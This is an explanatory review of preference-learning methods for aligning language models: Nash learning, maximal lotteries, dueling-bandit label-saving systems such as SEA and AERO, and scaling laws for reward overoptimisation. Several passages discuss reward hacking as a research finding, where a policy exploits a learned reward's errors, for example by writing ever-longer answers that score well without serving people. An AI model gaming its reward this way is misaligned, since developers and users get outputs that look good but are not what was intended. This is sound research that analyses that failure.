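*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) adapts the von Neumann winner to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Developers can build one by prompting a language model to choose between responses, then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. Because the network scores pairs, it can represent cyclic preferences and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula.

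With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the preference model gives the correct probability for each pair in the data, no matter how often annotators compared that pair. A reward model's scores do depend on how often each pair was compared when the Bradley-Terry model is false. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can therefore keep a preference model and add to it over several rounds of training. They acknowledge that with limited data, the preference model's accuracy still depends on which responses annotators compared.

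Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats. With a KL penalty on both players, the objective is:

maximise over π, minimise over π′: P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

P(π beats π′) is π's average win rate against π′ when each policy produces one response. The coefficient τ has the same role as β in RLHF. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

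For a fixed opponent π′, the first player faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward of response y is its win rate against π′. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, which therefore satisfies:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π | x)/τ) / Z(x)

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the response's win rate, which, unlike the reward, changes whenever the policy does. In the example, if the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives them probabilities of 24%, 48% and 28%. As τ shrinks, these approach the von Neumann winner's 33%, 50% and 17%. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, B and C have equal fitted rewards, so RLHF with a tiny β would instead split its answers equally between them. A policy that always answers B would beat that one 60% of the time.

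Ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without settling, because each improvement changes what counts as a good reply. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by repeating three steps:

1. Create an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy.
2. Use the preference model to estimate each response's win rate against that opponent.
3. Start from the opponent's probabilities and raise those of responses with high win rates.

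"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the regularization strength. At τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes a separate adjustable probability for every response, so it does not apply directly to a neural network.

In a text-summarisation test judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Against the same RLHF model, pure self-play won 48.9% of comparisons and a version trained only against the initial model won 14.8%, so the choice of training opponent mattered a great deal. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the RLHF model relied on a reward model and the others on a preference model, and the two may have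 differed in quality. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies a related algorithm when the model answers a prompt, instead of during training.

### When Nash learning mixes responses

Liu and colleagues, who proved that cycles rule out a matching reward, also show when Nash learning produces more than one response. They assume that no two responses are preferred exactly equally often and that the KL penalty is negligible. If there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other in pairwise comparisons, the policy always gives that response. Otherwise it mixes at least three, because any single response would lose to some other response, and a mixture of two would lose to the stronger of them, which ties with itself and beats the other.

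Liu and colleagues present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that under the Luce model, with weights between fixed limits, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n, and with large panels the rate approaches 1/n. But like their theorem about cycles, this result applies to majority votes of a finite panel. Across the whole population, the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner, so Nash learning would always give that response.

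Mixing also depends more on cycles than on how divided people are. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives the first, and it switches entirely to the second if the shares are reversed. Munos and colleagues give an example with a cycle in which small changes in the population change the Nash policy only slightly but make the RLHF policy jump from one response to another. As the two-response example shows, Nash learning can jump too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) addresses this sensitivity by optimising for the worst case over a range of plausible populations.

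Voting theorists have studied the same idea since the 1960s and now call it a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that Nash learning approximates this voting rule and argue that language models should follow it. In their example, five people choose a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five prefer blue to either alternative. If green is removed, blue wins the Borda count. The maximal lottery chooses blue in both cases.

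Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the choice of red as a failure. It could also be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. The rankings don't show how much those two people would mind blue.

Another, more general argument for maximal lotteries comes from an earlier theorem that two conditions single out this rule. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to finite groups of voters. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Composition-consistency requires, among other things, that adding near-copies of an option doesn't affect the probabilities of the others. A developer who accepts both conditions has a strong reason to use maximal lotteries, but neither condition concerns how much people benefit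 from the result.

### How fast a learner can find the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues prove convergence for a given preference model. Researchers have more recently studied how many comparisons a learner needs when it has to estimate the preferences as it goes.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple procedure. In each round, the current policy produces one response to a prompt and the reference policy produces another. An annotator picks the better one. The learner then fits a preference model to all the choices so far and uses that model's equilibrium policy in the next round. The procedure is greedy because it acts on the current estimate without deliberately exploring uncertain responses.

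Wu and colleagues measure a policy's regret by how far its penalised win rate against its worst opponent falls below the equilibrium value. They prove that the total over T rounds is at most, up to a constant factor:

e^(1/τ) · d · log(N · T/δ)

Here d is the eluder dimension of the class of candidate preference models, N is the number of candidates, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If d stays bounded or grows only logarithmically, regret grows far more slowly than the √T that earlier work guaranteed for general preferences. The result assumes that the class is finite and contains the true preferences, although Wu and colleagues say standard arguments extend it to infinite classes.

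Greedy sampling works because of the KL penalty. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium policy can change the reference policy's probability for any response by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). Any response the equilibrium policy is likely to give therefore keeps appearing in samples from the reference policy. But the bound is also multiplied by this factor, which is about 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weak for policies that move far from the reference.

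The logarithmic bound is also not directly comparable with Dudík and colleagues' √T bound. Dudík and colleagues count the regret of both responses, whereas Wu and colleagues leave out the regret of the response from the reference policy, which may remain poor throughout. Wu and colleagues also compare the learner with the equilibrium under the KL penalty rather than with the von Neumann winner. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the related point that, for learners that fit a reward model, logarithmic regret under a KL penalty need not indicate how quickly they identify the best response.

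Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, ask whether such fast learning is possible with penalties other than KL divergence. They use a model that allows cycles but needs far fewer numbers than a full table. In its simplest form, each response has two features, a and b, and the chance that it beats a response with features a′ and b′ is:

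P(y beats y′) = σ(a·b′ − b·a′)

If b is 1 for every response, this becomes σ(a − a′), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the reward. If b varies, the model can also represent cycles. Features of (1, 0) for A, (−0.61, 0.41) for B and (0, −1.39) for C reproduce the 60%, 70% and 80% in the example. The general model has d known features for each response and a hidden matrix that determines how they interact.

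Lee and colleagues prove that the error in a greedy policy is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated matrix, so halving the estimation error cuts the bound to a quarter. This holds for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature stays above a positive limit. The regret of greedy sampling is then at most, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors:

η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C

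Here η is the inverse of the penalty's coefficient, and C measures how well the available responses cover all directions in feature space. The bound depends linearly on η, without the exponential factor in Wu and colleagues' bound, but d⁴ is 10¹² for 1,000 features. The learner must also know the features and the link function, and the link's slope must stay above a positive constant. The model doesn't assume a reward for each response, but it keeps several other assumptions of reward-based methods.

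### Costs and the case for accepting them

Without assumptions about how win rates are related, learning them takes many comparisons. A table for 1,000 responses has 499,500 separate win rates, and comparing one pair gives no information about any other. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe general algorithms that need a number of comparisons proportional to the square of the number of options, which they attribute to making no assumptions about the table.

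Language models have too many possible responses to list a preference for every pair in a table, so Nash learning needs either a preference model that generalises to new pairs or a judge who compares responses throughout training. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the developers intended. Their experiment doesn't test this, and a preference model, like a reward model, is an estimate whose errors a policy could exploit. The stronger advantage is that a preference model predicts choices people can make, so developers can check a predicted percentage by collecting more judgments of that pair, without assuming that a reward explains it.

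Nash learning also gives little weight to how strongly people feel, so in the 70–30 example it chooses A although B has the higher average utility. The same problem can arise when everyone shares one Bradley-Terry reward. In another example from Munos and colleagues, responses X, Y and Z have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and we can suppose the policy must give X exactly twice as often as Y. The mixture of X and Y has a higher average reward than Z (0.73 against 0.69), but Z beats the mixture 50.5% of the time, so Nash learning chooses Z. Munos and colleagues use the example to criticise reward maximisation. If the rewards measure how much people value the responses, though, the mixture is better and Nash learning is wrong to choose Z. If the rewards only summarise how often people choose each response, there is no reason to prefer a higher average reward to a higher win rate.

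Defenders can reply that anonymous comparisons don't reveal average utility, so no method can reliably maximise it. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a problem of approximation under limited information. Nash learning does well by that standard because it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that this guarantee doesn't depend on using KL divergence to limit how far the policy can move. The proof works for any set of allowed policies that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members).

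This reply is strongest when developers have only anonymous comparisons. It is a weaker reason to use Nash learning if they can also ask people how much they care, or collect several judgments from each person. The guarantee also concerns the average over the whole population, and Brodkey and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to subgroups. A policy can meet it while serving a minority badly.

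## Dueling bandits on language models with simulated annotators

To apply a dueling bandit method to a language model, a developer treats each prompt as the context and two responses to it as the options, and an annotator picks the better response. One training run can take tens of thousands of these comparisons, so many researchers use a reward model as the annotator. Such experiments have a true reward because the researchers supply one in the form of the reward model.

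### From a preference oracle to a hidden reward

Liu and colleagues set out this correspondence in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, first defining the problem without a reward. A preference oracle, which can be a person or a model, compares two responses to a prompt. It has a fixed probability of preferring the first, and the learner sees only which response wins. Liu and colleagues define regret by win rates, as Yue and Joachims do, and seek a policy that is a von Neumann winner. They assume that every prompt has a response that no other response beats more than half the time, so a policy that always gives this response is a von Neumann winner. Preferences among the other responses can still form cycles.

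Liu and colleagues then adopt the Bradley-Terry model as "a standard assumption". Regret becomes a shortfall in hidden reward, averaged over the two responses, and the goal becomes the policy with the highest average reward. If the policy can give any response to any prompt, the two goals agree, because the response with the highest reward also wins at least half its comparisons with every other response. The goals can conflict once training limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, as in Munos and colleagues' example of X, Y and Z. Liu and colleagues do limit this movement in practice, so the Bradley-Terry assumption can change the learner's goal as well as how the learner estimates it.

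The algorithm requires a reward because it is a form of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the annotator's choices so far. It draws one from this distribution and acts as if that one were true. The draws differ widely at first, so the learner tries many kinds of response. As choices accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the learner settles on responses that score highly under nearly all of them.

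### How SEA picks a pair and updates the policy

No one can compute this distribution exactly for large neural networks, or search every possible response for the best one. Liu and colleagues' practical system, SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment), approximates both steps. It uses 20 small networks that start from different random weights and share a frozen language model of 0.4 billion parameters. Each serves as one plausible reward model. For every prompt, SEA works as follows:

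1. Sample 20 responses from the current policy.
2. Pick one of the 20 reward models at random and take its highest-scoring response as the first option.
3. Choose a second option from the same 20 responses.
4. Ask the oracle which option is better, and update the reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. Update the policy with DPO or a similar loss.

The rule in step 3 depends on who is judging. If the judges are users of a live chatbot, both responses should be good, so SEA keeps drawing reward models until one of them scores a different response highest. If they are paid annotators, who don't mind a poor response, SEA picks the opponent for which the reward models' estimates of the first response's chance of winning vary most. Suppose three reward models estimate that chance at 48%, 50% and 52% against B, and at 20%, 55% and 90% against C. SEA picks C, because the estimates for B are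 all close to 50% while those for C vary widely.

After the first 1,000 comparisons, SEA labels about 30% of the comparisons that train the policy with a randomly chosen reward model instead of the oracle. It does not use these labels to train the reward models, which would otherwise be learning from their own predictions.

### SEA's results on summarisation

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The models summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a budget of 50,000 comparisons. The simulated annotator was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then the top reward model on a public leaderboard. It scored both summaries in each comparison, but SEA received only the winner's identity. The same reward model was also used to evaluate the trained policies.

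SEA had the best win rate at all three sizes and with all three policy losses tested. To reach a given win rate, it needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as online DPO, which compares two random samples from the current policy. Two earlier methods that actively choose their comparisons, APL and XPO, were less dependable. APL learned much faster than online DPO at 1 billion parameters but no faster at 6.9 billion. XPO helped slightly at the smallest size but fell behind at the larger ones.

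The two rules for step 3 also worked as intended. The rule for live users produced the best responses during training, and the rule for paid annotators produced the better final policy.

In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the annotator. SEA still came first, but the order of the other methods changed. XPO now finished ahead of online DPO, and APL started fast but ended behind it. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the annotator. SEA's lead under a second, less regular annotator is better evidence for the method than another win under the reward model would have been.

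### Learning more complicated rewards

SEA comes without a proof that it finds a good policy. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves regret guarantees for a related method, which uses a neural network to estimate the hidden reward from choices alone. For each comparison, the method first picks the option with the highest estimated reward. It then picks a second option that maximizes estimated reward plus a bonus for differing from the first in ways that earlier comparisons have not covered.

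The paper's central theorem bounds the error in the estimated difference between two options' rewards, but not the error in a single option's reward, which comparisons can't reveal. The theorem assumes a bounded true reward and a suitable link function, and it requires a network whose width grows with the number of rounds. It therefore falls short of a guarantee about the networks developers use, although the paper presents it as a guarantee on the quality of reward models in RLHF.

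Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, extend this approach to choosing the prompts, or contexts, as well. Their method, Neural-ADB, picks the context containing the pair of options that differs most from what it has already compared. It aims to keep the policy's worst shortfall on any context small. They prove that this shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T comparisons, if the problem's complexity stays bounded.

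In the experiments, each option is a list of 20 numbers rather than text. A formula such as 10(x·θ)² gives its true reward, and the Bradley-Terry model generates the choices. Because the formula is known, the researchers can measure the shortfall in true reward exactly, which nobody could do with human annotators. Neural-ADB had the smallest worst-case shortfall for two of the three formulas and the smallest average shortfall for all three.

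### Saving labels on larger models

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied similar ideas at Google DeepMind to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 200,000 varied prompts. Their simulated human is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's feedback. It picks the winner at random, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, whereas SEA's oracle always chooses the response with the higher score.

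The learner samples 16 responses to each prompt and selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across 100 small networks. For example, the model might label the sentiment of a comment about drinking water "Positive.", "Positive sentiment." or "Neutral." Comparing the first two provides almost no information, so the learner selects answers that differ in meaning. The policy then learns from each response's predicted chance of winning, minus one half, plus a small positive constant. Without the constant, performance collapsed partway through training.

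With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices it would match standard RLHF trained on a billion. That projection is much weaker evidence, because it extends the curve for standard RLHF to 5,000 times as many choices as the data cover. The fitted curves also approach a win rate of 100%, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires the simulated human's reward to rise without limit.

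SEA asks the oracle about most prompts, even when its reward models agree on the best response. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, send only the contested prompts to the oracle. Each of 20 reward models votes for its favourite among 20 responses, and AERO measures the disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

vote entropy = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of votes for response j. The entropy is 0 if the vote is unanimous and 0.69 if it splits evenly between two responses. AERO calculates a threshold from each batch of prompts. The oracle labels the prompts above the threshold, and the reward models label the rest.

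On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used about 27,300 oracle labels per run, compared with 45,300 for SEA and 64,000 for online DPO. It also had a higher win rate than either for the same number of labels. When Singhal and colleagues chose the prompts for the oracle at random, at the same overall rate, the results were worse in all three runs, so the choice of prompts matters.

AERO saves oracle labels but uses more compute, about 160 GPU-hours over three runs against 67 for online DPO, so it is worthwhile only if labels are expensive. It also makes some labels itself, and when the researchers checked 6,381 of these, 23.6% contradicted the oracle. The automatic threshold may also be too cautious. A version that always sent the most contested 15% of prompts to the oracle reached a 66% win rate with 10,400 labels, while AERO reached about 64% with 27,000, although this was a single run.

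### Simulated people who disagree

SEA, AERO and Asghari and colleagues' method all learn from one annotator with one set of tastes. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulates a population instead. A tutoring chatbot can answer in six styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example. It shows two answers to each question, and a language model playing a student with a written profile chooses between them. The chatbot learns from earlier students which tastes are common and adapts to each new student over 24 questions. On students and topics not used in its design, it removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret of choosing styles at random.

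A language model playing a student has no built-in reward, so its choices could form cycles. To measure regret, Puech and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry scores to its choice probabilities for all 15 pairs of styles, separately for each student and question. These scores cannot represent cycles, so a chatbot could follow a student's actual choices and still incur regret.

Two of the authors checked the simulation on 204 comparisons by judging which answer the described student would prefer. The language model agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The model therefore simulates the described students about as well as these two people do. The check doesn't show that real students with such profiles would make the same choices.

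### A "reward-free" method with a utility

In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use duels while a model answers a question, without any training. One language model writes a pool of answers, compares pairs of them, and writes new answers based on the best so far. The researchers call this "reward-free" in the paper's subtitle.

Duel-Evolve assumes that every answer has a hidden utility, which it estimates by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. Thompson sampling uses these estimates to choose which answers to compare next, and the estimates also appear in the prompt that asks for new answers. The method therefore assumes and estimates a reward without observing one. It is "reward-free" in the sense that no outside scorer provides a number during the search, although on programming problems it did use a few public tests as rough feedback.

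The fitted utilities also depend on the researchers' design choices. Duel-Evolve has the model judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and keeps the result only if both verdicts agree. This removes many verdicts that reflect position alone, but it also widens the gaps between fitted utilities. If the model favours the better answer 70% of the time in each order, and the two verdicts are independent, the better answer wins 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of the remaining comparisons. The fitted utility gap is then twice what single verdicts would give. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so this does little harm when the aim is to find the best one.

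With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, Duel-Evolve answered 94% of 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems correctly, at least 20 percentage points more than any other method tested. With a 27-billion-parameter version, it solved 37.4% of 99 programming problems, over 12 points more than the other iterative methods. The search takes a lot of computation, with up to 1,800 answers per mathematics problem, but accuracy had already reached 90% after the first 10 of 150 rounds.

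These results were scored against an answer key and hidden tests, which the judging model could not influence. They are good evidence that a model's pairwise choices can lead towards a checkable outcome. They don't show that the fitted utility measures only correctness, since the model may well score a clear correct solution above a clumsy correct one. Karlekar and colleagues warn that the search will amplify the judging model's biases, such as a preference for confident answers. Dialogue and creative writing have no answer key that would reveal this.

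### Who labels and who evaluates

The experiments compare as follows:

| Work | What supplies the labels | What the algorithm receives | What the final evaluation measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, neural dueling bandits | A synthetic reward function | Choices | Regret in the hidden reward |
| Verma and colleagues, Neural-ADB | A synthetic reward function | Choices | Shortfall in the hidden reward |
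| Liu and colleagues, SEA | A reward model, or GPT-4o-mini in one test | Choices | Mainly win rate according to the same reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Random draws based on a reward model's scores | Choices | Win rate according to the same reward model |
| Singhal and colleagues, AERO | A reward model | Choices | Win rate according to the same reward model, and to two GPT-4 models |
| Puech and colleagues | A language model playing students | Choices, and ratings of how well each style suits the question | Regret in utilities fitted to the simulated choices |
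| Karlekar and colleagues, Duel-Evolve | The model that wrote the answers | Choices, and public tests for code | Correct answers and hidden tests |

None of these algorithms receives the annotator's reward. Where a reward model supplies the labels, a developer could replace it with a person and run the same algorithm, so the critics' objection that dueling bandits need rewards nobody can observe fails here too. But the evidence that the algorithms work comes from annotators much simpler than people.

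### What a simulated annotator leaves out

A reward model gives each response one number, so an oracle that always prefers the response with the higher number can't have cyclic preferences. Its preferences don't drift, because the model's weights are fixed during the experiment, and annotators can't disagree, because there is only one. The experiment therefore assumes that preferences are acyclic, stable and shared, although each of these is an open question about people.

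In the 70–30 example, A wins only 51.7% of human comparisons, and a reward model trained on them scores A slightly higher than B. If this reward model were used the way SEA and AERO use their oracle, it would choose A every time. Its labels would hide both the near-even split and the minority's strong preference. Drawing labels at random, as Asghari and colleagues do, would restore the 51.7% but would not reveal the two groups behind it.

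This also affects how many labels a learner needs. One answer from a perfectly consistent oracle shows which response it prefers. If people choose A 51.7% of the time, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 6,700 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that split from an even one. Few pairs are this close, but label counts based on a consistent oracle are still likely to underestimate how many labels are needed from real annotators.

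Simulated annotators also leave some parts of a method untested. AERO discards pairs that its reward models score as close to even, on the theory that the answers would be mostly noise. Its oracle has no noise, so the experiment can't show whether the filter would help with human annotators. The filter might do harm, since an even split can also reflect real disagreement between people. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle misses the randomness of human judgment and leave tests with noisy or human feedback to future work.

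SEA's reward models may be unable to represent the true reward exactly, because they share a base of 0.4 billion parameters while the oracle has 8 billion. Human preferences may also be more complex than the model that learns them, which is why Asghari and colleagues chose a large simulator.

### What the label savings show

If annotators behave like the simulator, these methods raise the simulated win rate with fewer labels. This is a useful result, and simulation lets researchers repeat an experiment with several random seeds and change one component at a time, which would be too expensive with people. A method that fails with a perfectly consistent annotator is also unlikely to work with an inconsistent one.

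It is harder to tell whether the policies became better for people, because the reward model that supplies the labels (the oracle) usually evaluates the policy as well. If the oracle overrates long answers, the policy learns to write them and then scores well for doing so. This design can reveal when the policy overoptimises the learner's own reward models, which are separate from the oracle, but it can't reveal errors in the oracle.

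Singhal and colleagues therefore also used two outside judges, both language models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares answers with a fixed reference, AERO raised the length-corrected score of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.7% to 44.4%, and SEA did equally well using more labels. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, the style-corrected scores were 17.0% for the starting model, 17.2% for AERO and 15.8% for SEA. These differences are within the margin of error.

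An experiment with human annotators could settle the matter more directly. One group could supply the labels that AERO requests, and a second group could compare the trained model with the original. Their choices would give a win rate, which can be measured, unlike regret in a person's hidden reward. The experiment would test the method on real disagreement and inconsistency, without assuming that a reward explains either.

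## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

Researchers can use a gold reward model to label comparisons, train a second reward model on those labels, optimise a policy against the second model's scores, and track the policy's gold scores. Typically the second model's scores keep rising while the gold scores level off or fall. A gold reward model is simpler than a person, but these experiments show how errors in a learned reward affect the policy.

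### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose a reward model's score equals the true reward plus a random error, where the reward and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The errors average zero across all responses, but they tend to be positive among the highest-scoring responses because a positive error makes a high score more likely. The top-scoring response out of 16 has an expected score 2.5 above average, but its expected true reward is only 1.25 above average.

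Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normally distributed rewards and errors:

expected gain in true reward = gain in score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

With errors like these, the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. It can fall if the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is terrible but outscores all the good ones. Best-of-10 sampling returns a terrible response about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. A test on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because only 0.2% of pairs contain such a response.

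Training makes this worse by moving the policy towards responses unlike those that annotators compared. If annotators always preferred the longer answer, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, until they are longer than any the annotators judged. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

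Collecting more comparisons of the reference policy's responses may not solve this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats it as a distribution shift, meaning that a model is used on different data from the data it was fitted to. If a reward model isn't flexible enough to represent the true reward everywhere, unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses give the best fit for those responses, but a different fit may be best for the responses the policy produces later.

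### The first systematic measurements

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

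Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let the initial policy's average gold reward be zero. These formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

PPO: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A higher α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a higher β makes overoptimisation cancel more of the gain. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under the PPO formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), but the formula fails for very small d, where it implies an infinite slope.

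Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). To test it, they extended the data to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the curve correctly.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its gold reward fell. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

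More comparisons also raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating α and β to the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how much optimisation a given dataset can support.

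### How comparisons and KL divergence limit the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study this question with a theoretical model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In the model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The learner has M comparisons, and developers chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come up. The initial policy chooses among relevant responses without any information about their rewards.

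If the trained policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain therefore has two separate limits, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from K holds even if the learner knows every reward. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Aouad and colleagues set f to t times a response's reward above the mean, where t is any positive number. Because the old policy ignores rewards, the inequality becomes:

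gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).

M limits the achievable reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The learner knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward. At best, it can pick the response with the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, and the expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

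For example, suppose one response in 1,000 is relevant to the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the data cover at most about 600 relevant responses, and the gain can't exceed 3.58σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by 17%, to 4.17σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can come close to the ceiling. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of those responses. The policy then draws a random subset of at most e^K relevant ones and picks the best. For large K and M, the gain is at least about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this is below the ceiling by at most a factor of roughly √2. The growth rate is the same when annotators' errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.

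The theorem explains why the gain levels off, but not why the true reward falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the reward model gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a model harder never lowers the average true reward. Real reward models can be overconfident about unfamiliar responses, so the true reward can peak and then decline, as Gao and colleagues found.

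### Testing the square-root law

In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 separate pairs per prompt. The team varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached with best-of-n sampling. They also tried exponential tilting, which approximates the optimal RLHF policy by reweighting the sampled responses by their scores.

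The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peak gold reward that each formula explained, for the smallest reward model with best-of-n sampling and error-free labels:

| Growth of the peak gold reward | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M for this reward model, because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the larger reward models and error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. When the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, the R² for √(log M) fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted about as well.

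The gold rewards for individual prompts weren't exactly normally distributed, so the law doesn't seem to depend on normality. But the researchers always collected 300 comparisons per prompt, so a larger M also meant more prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. They left training policies and using human labels to future work.

### Setting a training budget

A developer can use the theorem to decide whether to collect more data or optimise harder. If K is well below log(pM), the policy isn't using all the information in the comparisons, and more divergence can improve the policy. If K is well above log(pM), further divergence can't raise the ceiling and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM).

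Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so n can also grow tenfold. Doubling the attainable gain requires about four times the KL divergence, which raises the number of relevant responses the data must cover to the fourth power. In the earlier example, that number would rise from 600 to about 130 billion.

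Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer can use the rule to adjust a budget as the data grow but not to choose the initial budget. A developer could find a starting point by asking people to compare versions of the policy at several distances from the reference policy. A budget for best-of-n sampling also can't simply carry over to PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence to reach the same gold reward, partly because a policy can change in ways that have no effect on reward.

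### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality

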